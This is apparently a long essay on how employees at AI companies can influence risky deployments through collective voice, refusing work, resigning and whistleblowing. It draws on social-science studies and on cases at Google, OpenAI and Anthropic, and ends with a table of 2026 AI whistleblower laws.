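Suppose that 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 signs the petition. The employee with threshold 1 sees one signature and adds a second, which is enough for the employee with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have signed. If the employee with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the petition would end with one name, because everyone else would need to see at least two signatures before signing.

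The average threshold has gone from 49.5 to 49.51. Managers would see a revolt at the first company and one malcontent at the second, even though the two workforces have almost identical opinions. In general, signing stops when the number of signatures isn't enough to persuade anyone who hasn't already signed. At the first company each new signature persuades one more person, while at the second the first signature persuades nobody else.

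Willingness to sign isn't enough either. If all 100 employees had a threshold of 1, each would wait for someone else to sign first, and nobody would sign. If one of them had a threshold of 0 instead, that person would sign and the other 99 would follow. One signature can lead to 99 more or to none, and the person signing usually can't tell which. A petition's failure is therefore weak evidence that colleagues don't care, and its success is weak evidence that its author was unusually persuasive.

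In the model, the engineer could also recruit a co-signer before circulating a petition. If the first employee at the second company persuades any one colleague to do this, her petition opens with two names, which is enough for anyone with a threshold of 2 to sign, and the rest follow as before. In practice, nobody can know people's thresholds in advance, and they may change once managers respond. The model also applies only if people can see who has already acted, so even a good private email to the vice-president would not persuade anyone else to join.

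### When the listener is the boss

The people in these experiments were equals. In a company, the person who hears the objection often also decides the objector's pay.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. Because a single occasion was enough to count, the more telling figure is that only 51 per cent generally felt comfortable speaking up where they worked. Another 27 per cent could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, usually particular tasks rather than how the organisation was run. The engineer could probably report a failed safety test without much worry, but questioning the company's sales practice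 is the kind of thing people avoid.

The interviewees' most common reason for silence was fear of being seen negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. One man who had raised a concern about some policies was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He afterwards described himself as a "yes man". The belief that speaking up would make no difference ranked third, according to a summary NYU Stern posted in 2015. All 40 interviewees were part-time business students in one city who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the percentages are a poor guide to other workplaces.

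People learn some of this caution before they meet a particular boss. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. These include that employees should first have solid data or a solution, that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms careers. Thiokol's engineers faced a severe version of the demand for solid data the night before the Challenger launch. These beliefs also make it harder for an objector to win her colleagues' support. If she raises the matter privately to spare her boss embarrassment, her colleagues don't see that they would have an ally.

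Employees have some reason to be cautious about challenging managers. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris found that managers rated employees who spoke up to challenge existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up to support it, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. The engineer could reduce that risk by presenting logs as a way to enforce the policy already on the company's website. This would be true, and the vice-president would find it easier to accept than an accusation that he has been signing unsafe deals. But if she makes the request sound too routine, he may not notice that she is asking him to turn down revenue.

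### A hospital ward and a shop for new mothers

Two field studies show what happens after colleagues start to agree. In 2003 the body that accredits American medical training limited trainee doctors to 80 hours of work a week. Surgical trainees had often worked much longer, and many surgeons saw the long hours as part of becoming a surgeon. In *Operating Room* (2009), Katherine Kellogg compared two hospitals under the new limit. Both had reformers who wanted to change the working day and colleagues who defended the old hours, but only one hospital changed its daily practice.

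Kellogg traced the difference to what she called relational spaces, where reformers of different ranks could meet away from the defenders. An intern could go home on time only if someone else took over the patients and a senior trainee accepted this, so interns could not arrange it among themselves. In the hospital that changed, reformers at several levels worked out the new practice together and learned that they could rely on one another when a defender objected.

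Kellogg compared only two hospitals, so other differences between them could have affected the outcome. The reformers also had the backing of an outside rule, which the safety engineer does not. The comparison is therefore better evidence about turning a rule into a routine than about getting a rule adopted. Even so, it gives the engineer a reason to look for allies above and below her in rank as well as among other safety engineers. If the product managers have to delay a launch while the customer sorts out its logs, they need to have agreed to that beforehand.

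Catherine Turco studied a business selling classes and products to expectant and new mothers for *Difficult Decoupling* (2012). Its leaders presented it as a source of support for mothers, but they also needed the staff to sell. Many staff took the supportive mission seriously and resisted the selling. Decoupling, or keeping practice separate from stated policy, is usually convenient for managers, but it was hard to maintain here because the staff who had to carry it out believed in the policy.

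AI companies also recruit with missions, and an employee who quotes the company's own principles is harder to dismiss as disloyal. But Turco's staff were resisting a task they had to do themselves, face to face with customers. A safety engineer does not make the sale, so if the salesperson is happy to make it, the engineer's belief in the mission does not hinder it unless the sale also needs her work or signature.

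### What tech organisers met

*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from the technology industry, based on interviews with 44 people organising workers at 28 American workplaces. The interviewees included engineers, product managers, customer support staff and union employees. The study is about unionising, mostly over pay, layoffs and discrimination rather than AI safety. Three of its four authors had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they withheld some results that employers might use against organisers. The study is good evidence of the problems organisers faced, but it cannot show how often they succeed.

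Several of the accounts fit the threshold model. One worker became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing colleagues do so on Slack, the workplace messaging service. During mass layoffs, another worker's company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity, and organisers could no longer tell who still worked there. Organisers also expected managers to be watching, so many moved to private channels such as Signal. That protected them but made their support harder for undecided colleagues to see.

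Dismissals led some workers to organise and deterred others. At two workplaces, employees started union campaigns after managers fired colleagues who had spoken up, including a "beloved" coworker who had criticised management decisions. Elsewhere, repeated layoffs discouraged organising among people who feared they might be next. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign employee's right to stay in the United States to an employer, had to be careful about showing any support. A firing may anger colleagues who feel secure in their jobs but silence those who don't. Its effect would then depend on how the company had fared over the past year.

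Companies could also end a campaign without persuading employees that the organisers were wrong. One company offered every employee money to leave. Most accepted, and the union dissolved. At a start-up, investors withdrew their money after a union campaign became public. Managers told staff that voting for the union would probably put the company out of business, and the organisers lost the vote.

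Where campaigns succeeded, interviewees reported higher pay, better healthcare, more job security and protection from intrusive monitoring. Many also wanted a say over military and police uses of their work, but Sum and colleagues do not report a case in which interviewees changed such a use. One organiser said that the 2018 Google walkout had won no immediate material gains but had inspired people at other companies to unionise. This slightly understates the result, since Google changed its arbitration rule afterwards. But arbitration is a term of employment, and Google's executives kept control over how the company sells AI.

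An objector can persuade colleagues without changing the decision. Reaching senior managers may not change it either, as Alex Turner says he found at DeepMind. Asch, Moscovici and Centola measured what people said in front of their peers, and none of their experiments gave one participant the power to overrule the others. Colleagues who change their minds have the most effect on things they control themselves, such as which questions they ask in a review and what they are willing to sign. They can also influence an executive who relies on their approval or fears losing them, but the executive can still approve the deployment over their objections.

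### Before Thursday's review

Before speaking up, the safety engineer can privately ask each product manager what they think of selling without logs, and whether they would say it in the meeting. She should also ask what they will do if the vice-president pushes back, because an ally who backs down in front of everyone may leave her no better off than if she had objected alone. If one of them agrees to speak straight after her, the others will hear two objections before anyone has answered the first.

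She also needs to know whether the vice-president can stop the sale or has already promised it to someone above him. If he can stop it, she could tell him the day before what she is going to ask, so that he is less likely to feel ambushed when she asks it in front of her colleagues. If the decision belongs to someone who won't be in the room, that person may never hear about Thursday's discussion, even if it goes well. In that case she should ask for a meeting with the decision-maker, or use a formal channel for dissent if the company has one.

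Thursday may be too late for this sale. Once the salesperson has agreed terms with the agency, asking for logs means reopening the deal, and near the end of a quarter that may mean losing it. The request is much easier to accept while the salesperson is still drafting the proposal. If the terms are settled, the engineer might do better to record her objection to this sale and ask the group to agree conditions for the next one.

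She should bring a proposal the vice-president can accept. The agency may be unable to send logs out of a closed network, but it might keep them there and let a security-cleared inspector read them every three months. If he turns down even that, the technical difficulty of getting logs was probably not his reason for selling without them. If he accepts, she should ask before the meeting ends who will do the first inspection and what happens to the contract if the agency refuses to allow it.

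## Refusing the work or leaving: what it costs the employer

If the vice-president rejects even an inspection every three months, the safety engineer can refuse to test the model for this customer or resign. Either way, the company loses her work, whatever the vice-president thinks of her reasons. The harm to the company depends mostly on how soon someone else does that work.

### Putting numbers on a departure

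A simple formula for the effect has four terms:

effect = work withdrawn × share not restored × duration − inside influence lost

When someone refuses work or leaves, the delay to the project is the work withdrawn multiplied by the share not restored and by the duration. The work withdrawn is the fraction of the project's progress that depends on that person. The share not restored is the fraction of that work still undone after colleagues and a replacement have taken over what they can. The duration is how long the shortfall lasts. The inside influence lost is the delay the person could have expected to win by staying and arguing.

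Suppose that 1,000 engineers contribute equally to a product, and one of them resigns over military sales. (The numbers are invented.) For six months, colleagues and a new hire cover 80 per cent of his work, and after that the new hire is as good as he was. His resignation therefore delays the product by 0.001 × 0.2 × 6 months, or a little under an hour. If he had stayed, he would have had a one in 200 chance of persuading managers to hold the product back for two months, which is an expected delay of about seven hours. Compared with staying, resigning brings the expected launch forward by about six hours.

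Now suppose the product cannot ship without a component that only nine people at the company know how to build. Each of them does a ninth of the work and has a one in 20 chance of getting the two-month delay by arguing for it.

| Imaginary case | Work withdrawn | Share not restored | Duration | Delay caused | Influence lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer in 1,000 resigns | 0.001 | 0.2 | 6 months | Under 1 hour | 7 hours | Launch 6 hours earlier |
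| One of the nine resigns | 0.111 | 0.2 | 6 months | 4 days | 3 days | Launch 1 day later |
| One of the nine refuses but stays | 0.111 | 0.2 | 6 months | 4 days | None | Launch 4 days later |
| All nine refuse but stay | 1 | 0.9 | 6 months | 5.4 months | None | Launch 5.4 months later |

When all nine members of a team refuse the work, they cause about forty times the delay that one member causes by refusing alone. The other eight can cover for one person, but if all nine refuse, the company has to train a new team. Refusing also works better than resigning here, because the person who refuses is still there to argue. That advantage disappears if managers respond by dismissing him or leaving him out of meetings.

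The formula gives every day of delay the same weight, but a company with a bid due on Friday can lose the contract because of a four-day delay. It also measures only what happens to the employer's own product. If the customer can buy the same thing from a competitor, the employer loses money but the customer hardly waits.

The safety engineer faces a further difficulty because she tests the product and doesn't build it. Refusing to run her test holds up the sale only if the sale can't go ahead without it. If the vice-president can waive the test, the sale goes ahead on time with less testing, and she has withdrawn work that protected people. Before she refuses, she needs to know whether the vice-president can waive it.

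### The Group of Nine

In early 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from others on a network. The group was similar in size to the one in the last row of the table but differed in skill. The feature was not technically very difficult, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). By the formula, the refusal should have cost Google very little.

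The engineers' objections probably led Google to postpone the air gap feature, but the length of the delay is unknown. One person familiar with the events told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group had managed to reduce its scope. Both spoke anonymously, and Google declined to comment. In June 2018 it was unclear whether the company had dropped the feature or still meant to build it.

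Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, Google did not hold the certificates needed to store sensitive government data. Without measures such as the air gap, it might have struggled to win parts of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google had other people who could do the work, so its decision to give way suggests that managers were worried about more than the lost labour. The nine engineers were influential, and reassigning the work would have meant overruling them in front of colleagues who agreed with them. Those colleagues treated them as heroes, and current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the larger protests against Project Maven. The refusal worked partly as voice, because managers knew exactly what the engineers objected to.

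In October 2018 Google stopped competing for the JEDI contract, saying that it could not be sure the contract would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked certifications required for parts of the work. The refusal may have contributed to the second reason, but Google already lacked those certifications before the refusal.

In October 2021, Google announced the hosted version of Google Distributed Cloud, an air-gapped service that can run without any connection to the internet. This was about three and a half years after the nine refused the work, so they delayed it by at most that long. They probably caused much less of the delay, since Google had less use for the feature after giving up on JEDI, and the 2021 product did far more than separate one customer's machines.

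By the following month Google was pursuing JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and in December 2022 the Pentagon split that contract among Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Fortune (2021) reported that Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said activist employees had caught Google's leaders "flat-footed" in 2018 and suggested that the leaders had since become better prepared. Brown did not speak for Google, but if he was right, an employer can restore a larger share of the work after the first refusal, because managers learn to have other people ready. (Google employees were resigning over military contracts again in 2026.) The military could buy from Amazon and Microsoft throughout, so the nine may have cost Google some sales without depriving the Pentagon of anything.

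### When a worker dies

Resignations are a poor way to measure what a worker is worth to an employer, because people often resign when a company is already in trouble. Unexpected deaths avoid most of this problem. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) uses German administrative records to study 34,000 such deaths. On average, the surviving colleagues' wages rose after a death, and they became more likely to stay with the firm. Their pay would have stayed the same if employers could immediately hire an equally good replacement.

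The gains went to colleagues in the same occupation, who could do some of the dead person's work. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work had depended on that person. Workers cost more to replace if they had specialised skills or if few people in their occupation were looking for work in the area. A later version of the paper, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024), also estimated that replacing established employees is expensive.

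The employer is still worse off after it fills the vacancy. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), an earlier account of the research, notes that colleagues' wages stayed higher for a long time and concludes that new hires need time to learn skills specific to the firm. A safety engineer who knows which of her company's tests give misleading results may take a year to replace, even if a hundred people apply for her job. Her departure could also give the remaining safety engineers more bargaining power, since the company now needs them more, and they might use it to ask for usage logs or, equally, a pay rise.

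In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the loss of much rarer people, 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared the scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived. After a death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent, counting papers in highly cited journals more heavily. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing.

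The loss was larger, at 12.2 per cent, for coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the dead scientist's. Coauthors of scientists with good connections to funding bodies lost no more than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas, and they would not expect a similar effect from the death of a "humdrum" coauthor.

A company that loses a star researcher may therefore notice nothing for several product cycles. But the study measured what happened to coauthors wherever they worked, and those at the star's own institution fared no worse than those elsewhere, perhaps because the institution did something to make up for the loss. The stars in the study had also died, whereas a researcher who resigns can still publish, answer her old colleagues' questions and take her ideas to a competitor, so her employer may lose more by her departure than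 the field does.

### What ordinary turnover does to a company

Most departures don't involve a death or a star employee, and their average effect on performance is small. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (2013) combined 48 samples and found a corrected correlation of −0.03 between turnover and organisational performance. At that level, differences in turnover would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the differences in performance (the correlation squared). Another 2013 analysis, by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, found a correlation of −0.15, which would account for about 2 per cent.

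Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2017), in *Collective turnover*, combined the earlier analyses with newer work, for a total of 159 studies. They again found that organisations with more turnover performed worse, especially when managers were among those who left. The relationship was curved, so an extra departure did not always have the same effect on performance.

These averages combine employees the company badly wanted to keep with employees it was glad to lose. They also cover all kinds of workplaces, including many where a new employee can learn the job in a week. They give a protester reason to doubt that ten resignations will hurt a large company, but they do not show what happens when those ten include the only people who understand a required component.

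### Who follows, and who stays

A departure costs the employer more if others follow. In *Turnover Contagion*, Felps, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) surveyed staff at an American hospitality company and recorded who left over the next 18 months, then did the same at a Midwestern bank over two years. They measured how "embedded" people were: how well they fitted their job and community, how many ties they had there and what they would give up by leaving.

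People left less often when their colleagues were more embedded, even after accounting for their own embeddedness and job satisfaction. When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, a person's yearly chance of leaving was 8.5 rather than 15.4 per cent at the hospitality company, and 4.2 rather than 12.9 per cent at the bank. The bank's staff also reported whether they had been revising CVs or going to interviews, and colleagues' job-hunting appeared to explain much of the link. Felps and colleagues think that hearing about a colleague's interview makes leaving seem more possible.

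They did not observe what anyone saw or heard, however, and could not rule out a shared cause such as a bad branch manager. The departures were ordinary, mostly for better pay or opportunities. A later review, *The turnover contagion process*, finds abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover. A resignation over military sales may not spread in the same way, since a colleague who approves of the sales has no reason to copy it.

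That selectiveness is a problem for objectors. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers hire those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. Over time this leaves staff who think alike, and Schneider warned that such an organisation may not notice when it needs to change.

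Schneider and colleagues tested part of this in 1998 with personality data on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers within an organisation resembled one another more than they would by chance. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much of the resemblance came from people leaving. The study also measured personality rather than opinions, and people with similar personalities can disagree about selling AI to armies.

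Attrition could quickly reduce the share of employees who object. Suppose that 50 of a company's 200 engineers object to unmonitored sales, and that in one year 30 per cent of the objectors leave but only 10 per cent of the others do. If the company hires 30 replacements and three of them object, 38 of the 200 engineers object at the end of the year, and their share has fallen from 25 to 19 per cent. In Centola's experiment on names for faces, that was roughly the difference between a minority that changed the group's convention and one that did not.

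Contagion and attrition can happen together, because objectors talk to one another and a resignation is most likely to spread among people who share the objection. The company then has a serious staffing problem for a few months. Objectors have their best chance of winning a rule or a change in who makes decisions during that time, before the company fills the posts.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

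OpenAI's employees won the reinstatement of their chief executive, Sam Altman, by threatening to leave, although they were not objecting to a risky deployment. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had promised jobs to all the employees. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

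In the formula's terms, the employees threatened to withdraw nearly all the work, and the board had no prospect of restoring it. Because they never had to leave, they also kept their influence inside the company. These are close to ideal conditions for a threat. But the letter was only one pressure on the board. Investors also wanted Altman back, and a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, depended on the company surviving. Many signatories had reasons of both loyalty and money to sign.

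The outcome shows that staff can overturn a decision by the highest authority in an AI company, but not that they could do so to stop a launch. OpenAI had given its non-profit board the power to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later argued that the company could not be trusted to govern itself. In their view, the employees used their power to weaken a check on management. A safety objection would probably divide the staff, since some would think the risk exaggerated and others would stand to lose money from a delay. Staff who objected would also have trouble finding a rich investor to support them.

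### Google's Ethical AI team after Gebru

Timnit Gebru says that Google fired her in December 2020 after rejecting a research paper she had co-written. Google says that she resigned. Two weeks later, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020), her colleagues on the Ethical AI team wrote to management demanding that Google offer her a more senior post, remove a vice-president from their reporting line and commit publicly to academic integrity. They said that their research had to be able to contest the company's short-term interests.

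Gebru did not return. In February 2021 Google put another executive, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI research and promised new procedures for handling sensitive departures. The same month it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead, saying she had broken its rules on confidential data. Samy Bengio, a research manager who had supervised both women, resigned in April. Alex Hanna, who had sent the team's demands, left in 2022 for a research institute Gebru had founded.

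More people left, but mainly those who sympathised with Gebru. Google lost prominent researchers and much of its reputation in AI ethics, and the departures led it to change how it manages departures. There is no clear sign that they changed what Google deployed. The disputed paper criticised large language models, and Google released a chatbot built on one in 2023. It might have released the chatbot earlier without the dispute, though competition from OpenAI is a more obvious influence on the date.

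It is unusually hard to judge how replaceable Gebru was, because her job was both to lend Google's products legitimacy and to examine them critically. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that companies employ ethicists partly for the legitimacy their expertise gives products, while keeping control over how the ethicists apply that expertise to the company itself. A new head of responsible AI can restore the legitimacy within weeks, but the critical work may never return if the successor is less willing to publish criticism of the company's main products. Google would then have filled the vacancy, even though much of the work, as Gebru saw it, would remain undone.

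### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their resignations in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

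The resignations began the day after OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-4o, and did not stop its release. The people who left had been researching how to control future systems, so any work left undone reduced OpenAI's safety effort without delaying its products. If Leike's account is right, however, they also gave up little influence inside the company, because he had been asking for computing power and not getting it.

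OpenAI quickly named a replacement for Leike. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment research, but in August he left for Anthropic, a competing AI company that Leike had already joined. OpenAI lost their expertise, but it stayed in the field, so the employer's loss is a poor measure of the loss to safety.

Public resignations may also lead an employer to change its oversight, an effect the formula leaves out. Two weeks after Leike's post, OpenAI's board created a safety and security committee that included Altman. Criticism from departing staff may have prompted this, but OpenAI was also starting to train its next major model and had its own reasons to review its safeguards.

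### Leaving to found a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Few companies have lost so many senior people in their main line of work at once. OpenAI might have moved faster if they had stayed, but it still released ChatGPT less than two years later.

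The founders' case for starting a rival could hold even if their leaving didn't slow OpenAI down. Amodei has argued that a safety-minded company at the front of the industry can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its precautions. Some evidence suggests this has happened. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But the British government was asking AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so the others might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. The policies are also voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

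Critics reply that a new competitor makes everyone hurry. The best evidence for this is the launch of ChatGPT. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread within OpenAI in late 2022, and that its leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's existence sped up OpenAI's launch even while Anthropic was holding back its own model.

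There is evidence of influence in both directions, on written policies in one and on the timing of a product in the other. Weighing the two means guessing what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI, and whether another company would have taken Anthropic's place. The evidence for acceleration is somewhat more direct, because it describes how managers responded to a competitor. But it concerns a single launch, and ChatGPT would probably have appeared soon anyway.

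Anthropic also made it easier for other people to leave OpenAI. Leike joined the company within two weeks of announcing his resignation. An offer from a well-funded competitor makes a safety researcher's threat to quit more credible, but also makes it easier to stop arguing and leave.

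## Telling outsiders: when disclosure changes conduct

The safety engineer could also take her list of ten sales to somebody outside the company. The effect depends on what that person can do with it. A regulator might fine the company, a court might order it to stop, and a large customer might cancel its contract. To act, each of them needs to learn something new from her, and the sales must break a rule or standard. If no law requires usage logs and no customer minds their absence, the company may lose nothing even if a newspaper prints her whole list.

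Suppose again that insisting on logs would cost the company $4 million in lost sales. A 30 per cent chance of a $1 million fine from a regulator adds an expected cost of only $300,000, so managers keep selling without logs. Now suppose that a hospital group whose business is worth $20 million reads about the sales without logs and has a 30 per cent chance of leaving. The expected loss from its departure is $6 million, and managers who believe that figure will start insisting on logs.

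### Who exposes fraud, and what happens next

The best evidence on disclosure comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who revealed the reported frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent, and the media and auditors 14 per cent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the US stock market, revealed only 6 per cent. In a later version of the study, with 216 cases, the employees' share was 17 per cent, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

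Insiders clearly help detect fraud, but the study's percentages cover only frauds that came to light. The sample leaves out frauds that an employee reported and everyone ignored, so the study can't show how often reporting works.

*Who detects corporate fraud* (Business Ethics, 2010) quotes Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The researchers made an exception for employees who could bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where such suits are common, against 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers conclude that money helps explain who comes forward.

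In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde found that misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at companies accused of retaliating against whistleblowers, relative to similar companies with no such complaint. The difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, he studied 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation to the federal workplace-safety agency between 2003 and 2010. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, he suggests that after a complaint, managers expect a closer look from the SEC or another regulator.

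Wilde's data exclude whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint. Companies may also be most likely to face a complaint when their accounts are at their worst, and those accounts might have improved anyway. Wilde's comparison with similar companies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Investors react too. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8 per cent against the market in the five days around an employee's public allegation of financial misconduct, according to *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences*. The fall was 7.3 per cent when the employee alleged that managers had manipulated reported earnings.

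Staff reports can be useful even when they stay inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports that staff at more than 1,000 American public companies had made through internal systems, such as telephone hotlines. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies where staff used the system more, and where managers followed up more often, faced fewer lawsuits. An increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 per cent less paid in settlements over three years. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, therefore argue that heavy hotline use is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, and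 not necessarily that the company has more of them. But managers who encourage reports probably also run the company carefully in other ways, which could account for some of the difference.

### When the practice is legal

Fraud is already illegal when an employee reports it, so a prosecutor can use her documents to build a case. The sale without logs may be entirely lawful. Nobody can verify a prediction that an agency will misuse a model, whereas an auditor can check last year's revenue. The company also has no record of what the agency has done so far, because the network is closed. Unlike the managers in Wilde's study, the vice-president may have no regulators to worry about.

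Investors could even push the other way, because they lose money when a fraud comes to light but gain when the company wins a government contract. Publicity might also help the salesperson, because other agencies would learn that this supplier doesn't ask for logs.

The fraud studies are most relevant where a risky deployment also involves a false statement. If the company's website promises that it monitors every sensitive customer, and the company cites its safeguards to raise money from investors, the engineer can report the promise as well as the sale. The SEC has already charged two investment advisers with "AI washing", or overstating their use of AI, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But the company can correct the falsehood by deleting the promise, then carry on selling without logs.

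### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 a disclosure changed a rule at OpenAI within about a week. The company paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs, after a period of work. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested.

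Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit papers. He was risking vested equity that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put at nearly $2 million. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their resignations. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that staff had been correcting the exit papers for about a month.

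On 22 May Piper published company documents containing the threat to vested equity, some signed by Altman. They also showed OpenAI pressing a departing employee to sign within seven days. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise had been mutual, and said it was removing such terms from its standard exit papers.

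Altman's post was a statement, the letters to former staff were a single decision, and the new exit papers were a written rule. The change also affected incentives in one respect, because people who left no longer risked losing their savings by speaking. It did not affect OpenAI's deployment practice, since nobody outside management gained any say over what the company released.

The circumstances were unusually favourable. Piper had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute their contents. Readers needed no technical knowledge to think it unfair to take away pay that someone had earned. Those readers included OpenAI's staff and the researchers it hoped to hire, and they could work for a competitor instead. OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping the clause if, as Altman said, it had never used it. The engineer's list of sales has few of these advantages, because readers would need to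 understand why logs matter and the company would lose revenue by insisting on them.

If staff had already been correcting the exit papers for a month, the publicity mainly sped up the change and extended it to people who had already left. Kokotajlo's refusal in April could have prompted the corrections, though that is a guess.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

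The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and would let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

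Companies have gone furthest on contracts and reporting channels. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy first published in 2023, not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. In the same month OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which describes its internal channels and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Google staff still say that their contracts bar them from criticising the company in public. Companies have most reason to resist the request to let staff publish secrets as a last resort, and neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's grants it.

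A published policy becomes a working routine only if staff use the channel and managers act on what they hear. Stubben and Welch could measure both because a supplier gave them its records, but outsiders have no similar records for AI companies.

Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation, so a law that forbids retaliation may do little for the employee unless it also makes the employer prove its reasons.

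### What the law protected by late 2026

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody directly, so staff rely on section 740 of the state's labour law | Under section 740, a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The act applies from January 2027, while section 740 is already in force |
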